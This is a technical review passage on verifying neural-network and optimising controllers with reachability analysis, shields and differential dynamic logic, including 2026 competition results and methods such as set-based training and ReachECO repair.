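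| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The entries are the largest errors for a function whose values lie between 0 and 1. Xie and Alanwar prove that the Taylor method cannot work beyond the distance to the nearest such singularity, however high the degree. The Chebyshev method has no such limit, and for wide ranges the degree it needs grows roughly in proportion to the width.

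The limit is tightest for steep sigmoids, which designers use to blend smoothly between two control modes. When the enclosure is centred on the switch, the distance is π for σ(x) and πτ for σ(x/τ), so a sigmoid ten times as steep has a limit one tenth as large. The limit is looser away from the switch.

On the published settings of TORA, the cruise control loop and one ReachNN benchmark, all with smooth activation functions, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods both proved every requirement, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. Xie and Alanwar then enlarged TORA's initial set until the analysis failed. With the sigmoid controller, the Taylor method completed the run for sets up to 76 times the published width at either degree 4 or 8, and the Chebyshev method reached 102 times at degree 4. With the tanh controller at degree 4, the Taylor method reached 108 times and the Chebyshev method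 181. But if every variable must also stay between −2 and 2, both methods tolerate the same enlargement, because the true trajectories reach that limit before either analysis fails.

Switching to Chebyshev polynomials changed the verdict for two small oscillators, one with a rational damping term and one whose damping changes through a steep sigmoid. The Taylor enclosures diverged at steps 17 and 21 of 100. From the same initial sets, the Chebyshev method proved that both systems meet the safety requirement and reach the goal. This can happen with steep switching functions, but neither system contains a neural network, so these cases don't show how often it happens with trained controllers.

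The Chebyshev method has no advantage for ReLU networks, since it tied with the other method on a closed loop with a ReLU controller and did slightly worse on isolated ReLU layers. The proofs also concern a discrete-time model that advances the plant with a fixed Runge-Kutta formula. To cover the continuous motion as well, a tool would also need a bound on that formula's error and an enclosure of the states between steps. Xie and Alanwar describe both additions but don't use them in their experiments.

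## Which controllers can current tools verify?

The broadest test of current tools is the July 2026 competition for neural network controllers, which includes the cruise control example. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) were tested on 12 benchmarks, using the same server with a 64-core processor and almost a terabyte of memory. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, according to Sasaki and colleagues. The docking and navigation networks came from reinforcement learning, but most of the other controllers whose training they describe learned to imitate an existing controller.

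The table shows how long three of the tools took to complete a proof on nine of the tasks. A dash means the tool's developers reported no result.

| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
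| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227 s, smaller initial set | unknown | – |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its output continuously, so it analyses a different closed loop. The times are only a rough guide to the amount of computation because the tools use different programming languages, and CROWN-Reach analyses parts of the initial set in parallel, while JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes for TORA one after another.

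### From cruise control to a quadrotor

All four tools verified cruise control, in 0.1 to 3.2 s. They enclosed the distance between the cars and the required distance, and showed that the two enclosures do not overlap at any time during the 5 s. A loose enclosure can be enough for this task, because the cars start at least 27 m farther apart than required and each starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s.

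The quadrotor is much harder to verify. Its 12 state variables are three position coordinates, three velocity coordinates, three angles and three rotation rates. A neural network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the control inputs every 0.1 s. The aircraft starts level and not rotating, with each position and velocity coordinate between −0.4 and 0.4. It must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 s and stay in that range.

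CORA proved this in 33 s. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. It can use a graphics processor, but the published specification of the server doesn't list one. JuliaReach found a proof only after its developers shrank each of the six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, and that run took 10 s. Covering the original set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs, which is more than 300,000 years at 10 s each. Both JuliaReach runs used the same plant, network and horizon, so the size of the initial set explains why only the second found a proof.

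In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues found that CORA's enclosure for a 12-variable quadrotor did not contain some simulated trajectories, which is a reason for some caution about CORA's result here. But CORA has changed since then, and CROWN-Reach produced the same result with a different method.

### Why spacecraft docking remains unsolved

The docking benchmark has only four state variables and a linear plant, yet no tool has verified it for the full initial set. A spacecraft approaches a target, and its speed in metres per second must stay below

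0.2 + 0.002054d,

where d is the distance to the target in metres. Each position coordinate starts between 70 and 106 m, and each velocity coordinate between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons sets the thrust once per second, and the requirement covers 40 s.

The nonlinear speed limit can't fully explain the difficulty, although Sasaki and colleagues attribute it to this limit, the only requirement of its kind in the competition. JuliaReach verified the same limit in 7 s for starting velocities between −0.14 and 0.14 m/s. CORA's enclosure also grew out of control while the simulated trajectories stayed stable, and this growth doesn't depend on the requirement.

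The initial set also comes within 0.007 m/s of the speed limit. At the worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and approaches at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s. Without thrust, it would exceed the limit after about 11 s, so a proof has to show that the network brakes in time. Since the spacecraft has a mass of 12 kg, an extra 0.1 N of thrust in the wrong direction changes its speed by 0.008 m/s over a one-second control step. If the enclosure of the network's output is 0.1 N too wide in that direction, the margin is gone after one step. Halving the starting velocities raises the margin to about 0.2 m/s.

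The problem becomes tractable with controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and apply one fixed thrust in each. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained three new docking controllers of this kind by reinforcement learning. The verifier splits the set of states along the cell boundaries, so it can use the exact command for each piece instead of approximating a network. To limit the number of pieces, it can merge those that lie in the same cell.

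Kresse and colleagues proved all three controllers safe until they dock, which takes more than 850 control steps. Their initial region contains the competition's. One controller needed no changes. For the other two, an automatic procedure altered the command in 5 cells and 3,309 cells respectively, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Verification and repair together took between 15 and 65 minutes. Docking can therefore be verified even with a reinforcement learning controller and a speed limit. The competition's own network, which uses smooth tanh neurons, has not yet been verified.

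### Cart-pole and frequent control

In the cart-pole benchmark, a network balances a pole by moving the cart underneath it. From 8 to 10 s after the start, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The network acts every 0.02 s, so the analysis must go through the network 500 times, ten times as many as for cruise control.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures too wide. For example, if the controller halves any deviation every second and the tool adds a fixed error r at each control step, the enclosure levels off at about 15r with steps of 0.1 s and about 73r with steps of 0.02 s. With shorter steps, the controller has less time to shrink the old error before the tool adds a new one. Some real errors vary with the step length, however. An error in the command, for example, has less effect in a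 shorter step because it acts for less time.

The target is also very small. The cart's starting position can vary by 0.2, but its final position can vary by only 0.002, so the enclosure has to shrink a hundredfold along with the true reachable set.

CORA was the only tool to verify a version of this task. Its developers shrank each starting range to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original four-dimensional volume.

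### Proving that a controller fails

To falsify a requirement, JuliaReach picks a single starting state and computes a flowpipe from it. If the flowpipe at some moment lies entirely outside the permitted region, the real trajectory does too, which proves the violation. This is much easier than proving safety because a flowpipe that starts from a point stays narrow for longer. CROWN-Reach instead searches for violations by sampling simulated trajectories.

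The double pendulum has two links and a motor at each joint, and its benchmark includes two controllers. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1.0 and 1.3 for each of them, but the requirements differ:

| Controller | Control step | Permitted range of each variable | Duration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "less robust" | 0.05 s | −1.7 to 2 | 1 s | verified by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
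| "more robust" | 0.02 s | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 s | falsified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |

The controller labelled more robust fails, but it also has stricter limits, so the two verdicts don't show which controller is better. JuliaReach started from the corner where all four variables equal 1.3 and found a violation within 18 control steps. This took 0.4 s, while the proof about the other controller needed almost 14 minutes and 72 boxes.

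The airplane benchmark shows that tools can disprove a requirement quickly even when the system has many dimensions. It has 12 state variables and its network has six outputs, the most in the competition. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each disproved the requirement in less than 7 s. JuliaReach again started from the highest corner of the initial set, and the aircraft drifted too far sideways within seven control steps.

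Verdicts can also depend on how a tool simplifies the task. In VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot can often respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. The tools instead tested fixed strategies. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach tested only the middle strategy, so its "verified" result for this climb rate does not mean that the full requirement holds.

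### Is the plant or the network the harder part?

For most of these benchmarks, the plant seems to cause more of the error than the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER encloses both the plant and the network between linear bounds and links all the control steps in one calculation. When the bounds are too loose, it can split the range of a state variable at any time step or the input range of a neuron, and it chooses the split it estimates will help most.

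In these tests, CLIPPER always chose to split a state variable rather than a neuron. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the networks are small and the plant causes most of the error affecting the result. In the first pass, only seven of the unicycle network's 500 neurons had an input range that included zero. The others stayed on one side of their kink, so they caused no error.

Splitting at later time steps also helped. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces in each case, it made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set did.

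Eight of the 12 tasks had requirements that hold, and CLIPPER verified six of them. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools it was compared with could verify the quadrotor or docking tasks. Docking is probably an exception to the finding about the plant, because its equations are linear and need no approximation. The error there must come from the network and the shape used to store the set.

These tests used a simplified model that moves the state in a straight line during each control step. This simplification can change the verdict. For example, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified that the single pendulum meets its requirement in continuous time, but the simplified version violates it.

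Larger networks can become the main obstacle to verification. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system whose controller works from camera images. The plant is linear and has two state variables, distance and speed. The network consists of an image generator, which stands in for the camera, and a convolutional network that controls the brakes. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the state space into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor disprove safety for 3,868 of them. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of these, some by a simple argument about braking distance that needs no analysis of the network. The other 2,752 remain open.

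### Controllers that optimise while they run

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every control step instead of using a trained network. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* analyses two that use gradient descent, which improves a planned series of commands by repeatedly changing it in the direction that lowers a cost function. The analysis has to enclose each of these updates as well as the plant's motion.

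| | Planar quadcopter | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planned ahead | 4 | 6 |
| Gradient steps per control step | 5 | 8 |
| Gradient steps over 5 s | 250 | 400 |
| Width of the initial set | 0.00002 in each position coordinate | 0.0001 in the cart's position |
| Computation time | 71 minutes | 5.4 hours |

All the other state variables start at exact values. Much of the problem is the size of the gradient formulas. For the first cart-pole command, the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

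The networks for TORA's ReLU task and the unicycle learned to imitate controllers that optimise in a similar way. Current tools verify these networks in seconds or about a minute, from initial sets hundreds of times as wide. The comparison is rough because the plants and computers differ, but it suggests that a designer who wants a proof may do better to train a network to imitate the optimiser and verify the network, though the proof would not cover the optimiser itself.

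### Changes since 2025

The 2026 competition reused the 2025 benchmarks and hardware, and the verdicts of the four returning tools are essentially unchanged. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records a fifth participant, NNV, which did not return in 2026.

The main change is in JuliaReach's speed:

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s |
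| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 40 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s |
| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s |

JuliaReach's developers reorganised their Taylor model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower. Some of the speedup may therefore only recover lost speed. Even with the faster code, JuliaReach could not verify the full quadrotor or docking tasks because its enclosures are still not precise enough.

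## How can reinforcement learning use reachability analysis?

The competition tools had to verify each network as it was, but someone training a controller can change the network. Networks that earn similar rewards can differ enormously in how hard they are to verify, and reachability analysis can steer training towards the easier ones. It can also help correct a network that fails verification, or check each action while the controller runs.

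### Training on sets of states

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) builds on deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the controller and maps a state to an action. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

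Their version replaces each state s with a small box that contains every state within ε of s in each coordinate. The box represents errors in what the controller observes. The program passes it through the actor and gets a zonotope that encloses all the actions the actor could choose. If there is one action variable, and the zonotope has centre c and generators g₁, g₂, …, its width is d = 2(|g₁| + |g₂| + …). The actor's training then minimises

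−Q(s, c) + (η/ε) · ln d,

where Q is the critic's estimate and η sets the weight of the penalty. The first term favours a high reward for the central action, the only one that the simulator executes. The second favours a narrow set of actions. In a more expensive variant, the program also passes sets through the critic and penalises the spread of its estimates.

A controller u = −kx shows the effect. An observation error of up to ε lets the action vary over an interval of width 2kε, so a smaller k reduces the penalty. But a small k makes the controller slow. In the loop x⁺ = x + 0.5u, k = 1 halves any deviation at each step, while k = 0.2 removes only a tenth of it. Wendl and colleagues observed this trade-off with a quadrotor that moves only up and down, where the most robust controller flew more slowly and reached its goal later.

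The controllers were compared by a guaranteed lower bound on their total reward. When the reward is minus the weighted distance to a goal, the state in each enclosure farthest from the goal gives the worst possible reward at that time, and the sum of these rewards is the bound. Set-based training produced controllers that CORA could verify for values of ε up to nine times as large as with other training methods. One of these methods, adversarial training, searches for individual harmful errors and trains the controller against them. It helped against the kind of error it had searched for but didn't improve the guaranteed bound over ordinary training.

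The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition, in which a robot must avoid a square on its way to the origin, tests whether the benefit carries over to other tools. A network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons sets the robot's turning rate and acceleration every 0.2 s. Sasaki and colleagues report results for one controller from ordinary reinforcement learning and one from set-based training:

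| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s |

The plant, initial set and requirement are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the weights. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 640 parts for the ordinary controller and only 25 for the set-trained one. CORA also needed splitting for the ordinary controller. (As before, immrax assumed continuous updates.)

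CORA's speedup is about 180-fold, while CROWN-Reach's is only sixfold. One likely reason is that Wendl and colleagues implemented their method in CORA, so the training shrinks the sets that CORA computes. CROWN-Reach also analyses the parts in parallel, so it saves less time when there are fewer of them. The benchmark has only one controller of each kind, so it can't show how much these speedups vary between training runs.

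The extra training time is small by comparison. On a server with a graphics processor, ten rounds of training on the navigation task took 2.4 s with single states, 4.4 s with sets in the actor only, and 12.4 s with sets in both networks. A low penalty at the end of training doesn't prove anything about the closed loop, so the controller still has to pass verification.

### Differentiating through the flowpipe

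Set-based training narrows the range of each action without calculating how the plant responds. DiffReach, Shen and Chou's tool that encloses networks between parallel linear bounds, can account for this response. It computes an enclosure of the closed loop over many control steps, then the derivative of the enclosure's size with respect to every weight in the network.

This is possible because the size of the enclosure is computed from the weights by a long sequence of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so the chain rule gives the effect of a small change in any weight. Software for training networks applies the chain rule automatically, but it runs fastest when every array has a fixed size, and the polynomials in Flow* gain and lose terms during a run. DiffReach therefore keeps only constant and linear terms and, optionally, products of time with another variable. Everything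 else goes into the remainder. An enclosure for n state variables then takes on the order of n² numbers, and a graphics processor can compute many enclosures at once.

If x starts between −1 and 1 in the earlier loop, x⁺ = x + 0.5u with u = −kx, the set of possible states after one step has width 2 − k, for any k up to 2. The derivative of this width with respect to k is −1, so training to reduce it raises k. The penalty on the action set lowers k. The width penalty addresses an unknown starting state and the action penalty addresses observation error, so a designer who cares about both would have to balance the two penalties.

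Shen and Chou minimise

E + λ · ln(1 + V),

where V is the sum of the widths of all state variables over all steps, E is an ordinary training error and λ is a weight. In their experiments, E measures how closely the network reproduces the commands of an existing controller and the motion that results. Their controllers therefore learned by imitation. The penalty itself doesn't depend on this choice, so the same term could accompany a reward.

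Early in training, the enclosures can become so large that their derivatives are useless. The program therefore starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it. Over the same period, it shrinks the initial box to its intended size.

Shen and Chou tested the method on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, with 1,000 random initial sets. The penalty made the enclosures much tighter and the tracking only slightly worse. Long horizons remained difficult. For the quadrotor's controller, the median volume of the enclosure was 1.9 times that of a dense sample of reachable states over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the long-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs that became unstable from 42% to 24%.

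The method is also fast enough for planning. The planner generates many candidate action sequences, encloses the outcome of each, and adds a penalty if the enclosure violates a safety constraint. On a real robot arm, it did this about ten times per second. But the planner weighs the penalty against its other objectives, so it can still choose a sequence whose enclosure violates a constraint. For the pushing task, the plant model is a network trained on simulated data, so the enclosures bound that network's predictions.

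### Repairing a controller that fails

Training a controller further after it fails verification changes its policy everywhere and can introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues continued training several cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps with a reward based on the safety requirement. None became safe in every simulation, and in some runs the reward fell sharply.

Their own method, ReachECO, changes only selected parts of a controller. It works on controllers with one fixed action per cell, like those they verified for spacecraft docking.

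Changing the action just before a violation is often too late. A car that closes on an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop. If verification finds a possible crash from 10 m away, no action at that point helps, and the repair must start at least 30 m earlier. States from which a violation is unavoidable form the losing set. ReachECO searches backwards for a point where intervention still works:

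1. It advances the enclosure one control step at a time until it finds a box of states from which the controller's action may be unsafe.
2. It tries other actions for that box, and accepts one only if the enclosure stays safe for the whole step.
3. If no action works, it goes back one step. There it looks for an action after which every resulting box has a safe action of its own. If that fails too, it goes back further and requires a correspondingly longer safe continuation.
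4. Once every failing box has a safe continuation, a constraint solver picks one action per cell that satisfies all of them, with a preference for actions close to the original ones.
5. It resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The solver is necessary because two boxes in the same cell must receive the same action. If their continuations require different actions, the search backtracks further. The procedure succeeds when the enclosure reaches the horizon, or when all the new boxes lie inside the previous step's boxes. In the second case, later steps add no new states, so the controller is safe indefinitely.

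Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the procedure returns as verified is safe for the plant model, and that the procedure always terminates. If it tries every action and the solver doesn't run out of time, it also finds a repair whenever the same enclosures could certify one. Otherwise it may return "unknown".

They repaired five cruise controllers for a car following another that drives at constant speed. The initial set covered distances up to 100 m and included about 96% of the states in that range from which braking can still prevent a crash. All five repaired controllers were safe for unlimited time, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. So making a controller safe need not lower its reward, at least when the original controller is poor.

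When the exact losing set was known, repairing and verifying the controllers took 2 s and changed about 8% of their actions, whereas retraining them on the failures that a verifier found took 25 s and changed 97%. Without that knowledge, the search is much harder. For distances up to 30 m, it took 163 s if the program recorded no losing states and 29 s if it recorded them as it found them. At 100 m, the search has to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions per step, that allows up to 285 billion action sequences, so Kresse and colleagues let the program try only full braking, and it took 19 s.

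Another test used a car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller never hit an obstacle in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification could not rule out a collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s and proved the repaired controller safe. Several of these cells lie in regions that the simulated runs almost never entered. The original controller may have had rare failures there, or it may have been safe and the enclosure too wide to prove it, so a repair can change a controller that was already safe.

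The method doesn't apply directly to ordinary ReLU or tanh networks, whose actions vary within any such cell. Kresse and colleagues also say the main remaining challenge is systems with more state variables.

### Shields that check every action

A shield is a program that checks each of the policy's actions before the plant receives it and replaces any that could lead to harm. The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also holds while the policy is still learning. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys 47 publications on methods that give hard guarantees both during and after training.

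With a shield, an action counts as verified only if every state that could follow it is safe and also has a verified action. Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough, because a car can be safe now but already moving too fast to stop in time. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts in a state with a verified action and each verified action leads only to safe states that also have one. The shield therefore always has a verified action to execute, however long the system runs.

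This definition refers to itself, so the shield needs a finite way to check it. For example, it can keep a fallback plan, such as braking to a standstill. Before executing an action, the shield computes a flowpipe for that action followed by the plan. If the whole flowpipe is safe and ends in a set where the system can safely stay, such as the states at rest, the shield executes the action and stores the plan. At the next control step, the shield tests the policy's new action with a new plan. If the test fails, it continues with the stored plan, whose flowpipe already covers the current state.

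Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, 11.5 m from a wall, and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. The policy proposes holding the speed for another 0.1 s. That would leave 10.5 m, which is enough, so the shield allows it. The policy then proposes the same action again, which would leave only 9.5 m. The shield rejects it and brakes as planned, and the car stops 0.5 m from the wall.

Such a shield can treat "unknown" as "no", so a wide enclosure or a calculation that takes too long only makes the car brake when it could have driven on, without making the shield unsafe. For a verifier that runs in advance, however, an "unknown" leaves open whether the controller is safe.

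A shield can also use a control invariant set computed in advance. From every state in such a set, some action keeps the system inside despite disturbances. While the system runs, the shield only has to check that the enclosure for the next step lies in the set. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute such sets in almost any shape, but Krasowski and colleagues call it infeasible beyond four state variables. The computation needed by set-based methods such as CORA's usually grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Other shields take the allowed actions from proofs in differential dynamic logic.

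Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by what they do with unverified actions. Suppose the possible accelerations range from −4 to 4, the shield has verified those from −1 to 1, and the policy's output is 2:

| Kind of shield | What it does | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | executes the fallback or a random verified action | some value from −1 to 1 |
| Projection | executes the closest verified action | 1 |
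| Masking | rescales the policy's whole range to the verified range | 0.5 |

Replacing an unverified action with a fallback needs only a yes-or-no check of one action, so it is the practical choice when there is no time to compute the whole set of verified actions. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem, and during training it makes the policy explore the boundary of the verified set too often. Masking needs a reasonably large set of verified actions in advance. If the policy chooses from a finite list, masking sets the probabilities of unverified actions to zero and scales up the probabilities of the others.

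Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds on an inverted pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five reinforcement learning algorithms with ten training runs each. The shielded systems never violated the requirement, while the unshielded ones still did after training converged. The disturbances came from the range that the shields assumed, so the lack of violations was already expected from theory.

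In the quadrotor task, replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened least often. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened raised replacement's average above that of the unshielded policies, presumably because the policy learned to avoid actions that the shield would reject.

A shield also has to finish its calculation before the next action is due. The 2016 program for three cars in a row met its deadline with little time to spare. DiffReach now takes 0.2 s on a graphics processor to enclose 2 s of motion of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total.

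### When the weights change or the model is missing

Set-based training, differentiable reachability and repair all lead to a proof about one set of weights, so a controller that keeps learning needs a new proof after every update. At the speeds measured in the competition, CORA would take 38 minutes to check 1,000 versions of the set-trained navigation controller and almost five days to check 1,000 versions of the ordinary one. A shield doesn't need a new proof when the policy changes, because its proof doesn't involve the policy.

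All these methods need a model of the plant, whereas many reinforcement learning algorithms don't. Wendl and colleagues point out that current verification tools don't support the complicated dynamics of popular simulators such as MuJoCo. They could therefore show that set-based training made the controller of a simulated hopping robot more robust to the errors they tested, but they couldn't guarantee a bound on its reward.

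Krasowski and colleagues explain that a shield's model can be much simpler than the simulator, as long as it covers all of the real system's safety-relevant behavior. A designer can ensure this by adding a large enough disturbance to a simple model. But a larger disturbance widens every enclosure, so the shield rejects more actions. Uncertainty about the plant therefore lowers reward even when the policy's own actions would have been safe.

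## How can a proof cover unlimited time?

A flowpipe ends at its time horizon. Current tools verify the cruise control loop for 5 s, or 50 control steps, but a driver may leave cruise control on for hours, and each hour contains 36,000 steps. The enclosures would have to stay tight through all of them unless some step adds no new states.

A proof by induction can cover unlimited time without tracing the system's motion. It uses a loop invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. If no unsafe state satisfies the condition, the system is safe after any number of cycles.

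### Writing the loop as a formula

Differential dynamic logic (dL) expresses such claims as formulas, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks their proofs. The closed loop becomes a hybrid program, built from these statements:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | sets x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | continues only if Q is true |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
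| a ∪ b | runs either a or b |
| a; b | runs a, then b |
| a∗ | runs a any number of times, including zero |

The formula [a]P means that P is true after every possible run of the program a. A safety claim usually has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe,

where "ctrl" chooses the inputs and "plant" contains the differential equations. The loop may repeat any number of times, and the differential equation may stop at any moment. "After every run" therefore covers every moment of the system's operation.

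To prove the formula, the user proposes a loop invariant J and proves three simpler formulas:

- init → J: the invariant holds at the start.
- J → safe: no unsafe state satisfies the invariant.
- J → [ctrl; plant] J: one control cycle preserves the invariant.

### Differential invariants

A single cycle still contains a differential equation, which may have no usable solution. The proof can instead use a differential invariant, a condition that the motion preserves. The proof then requires only the rate at which some quantity changes, which follows directly from the equation.

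Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, gives the example of a point that moves according to

x′ = ux + y, y′ = −x + uy,

where the controller may reset u in every cycle to any number that isn't positive. With u = 0, this is the rotation in Moore's example. The quantity x² + y² changes at the rate

2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy) = 2u(x² + y²),

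which is never positive. A point that starts in the disc of radius 1 therefore stays there for ever, whatever values of u the controller picks.

The 2026 competition for nonlinear systems shows how much time this can save. Its Robertson benchmark models a chemical reaction between three substances:

x′ = −αx + βyz, y′ = αx − βyz − γy², z′ = γy².

Here α is 0.4, while β and γ are large. Parts of the reaction are much faster than others, which forces numerical tools to take very short steps. The tools had to compute a flowpipe for 40 units of time and keep the width of x + y + z below 10⁻⁵. Geretti and colleagues report these times:

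| Tool | β = 10², γ = 10³ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁵ | β = 10³, γ = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 25 s | 92 s | 217 s |
| Ariadne | 111 s | 450 s | 594 s |
| CORA | 151 s | 239 s | 310 s |
| DynIbex | 831 s | 5,589 s | 6,432 s |
| KeYmaera X | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |

If you add the three right-hand sides, every term cancels, so x + y + z never changes. KeYmaera X proved this in 326 steps. The proof covers all values of α, β and γ, every starting state and unlimited time. Unlike the flowpipes, it doesn't show how much of each substance is left at time 40.

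For the predator-prey model with the circular guard, KeYmaera X took 1.7 s to prove that e^(−x−3y)·x·y³ stays constant along every trajectory with positive populations. It could not prove how trajectories cross the circle, because the remaining question about real numbers was too hard for its arithmetic solvers.

A computer can sometimes find the invariant automatically. PRoTECT, another entrant, searches for barrier certificates, which are functions that never rise along a trajectory and are higher everywhere in the unsafe set than anywhere in the initial set. It found certificates for the Laub-Loomis enzyme model in 4.4 s, and they hold for unlimited time. But PRoTECT relies on numerical optimisation, so its certificate for the coupled Van der Pol oscillators is valid only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. That certificate also covers only 7 units of time.

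### A control envelope

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain how to handle a controller with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p > 0 on a line and must never reach p = 0. At least once every T seconds, the controller picks a velocity v, which takes effect immediately. The program is

ctrl: v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)
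plant: t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

The loop invariant is p > 0. After t seconds of a cycle, the car is at p + tv. If v is zero or positive, that position is at least p. If v is negative, it is at least p + Tv, because t is at most T, and the test in the controller ensures that p + Tv is positive. So the car's position stays positive throughout the cycle, and the next cycle starts with p > 0.

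The rule p + Tv > 0 is a control envelope, which specifies the allowed actions in each state but not which one to take. The proof therefore covers every controller that satisfies the rule. For example, a controller with T = 0.1 s might always set v = −5p. The car then halves its distance to zero in every full cycle but never reaches it. A flowpipe with any fixed error per step would soon overlap p = 0.

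More realistic envelopes include braking distances. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train at position x that must stop before a point e. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. Braking is always allowed, and the train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and then braked. The loop invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train could still stop by e if it braked now.

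With A = 0, the rule gives the same decisions as the flowpipe-based shield for the car approaching a wall. But it needs only a single comparison, because the proof already covers the car's motion.

### From an envelope to a check on single actions

An envelope can't run as a controller, because "v := ∗" doesn't say which velocity to choose. ModelPlex, a procedure in KeYmaera X, turns the envelope into a formula that checks the choice of another controller. The formula compares each variable before the decision with its value afterwards, which a plus sign marks. For the simple car it is

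p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0.

The controller must leave the position alone, choose an allowed velocity and reset the clock.

ModelPlex starts from the question of whether some run of "ctrl" leads from the old values to the new ones. It removes the program statements one at a time. The assignment "v := ∗" can produce any v⁺, so it adds no condition, while the test adds p + Tv⁺ > 0. Each step has a proof in dL, and the result is arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly.

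ModelPlex can also produce a formula that checks, while the system runs, whether the observed motion fits the plant's equations. This check detects some mismatches between the model and the real system. Such mismatches matter because, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses, proofs apply to a real system only as far as the model is adequate.

### Monitoring with a fallback

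The most direct use is a shield that replaces rejected actions with a fallback. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) automates every step from a dL proof to a program that does this. Its test case was a small robot that must not drive into obstacles. The robot may choose any speed up to its maximum V when its distance from the obstacle is at least εV, where ε is the longest control cycle. Otherwise it must stop.

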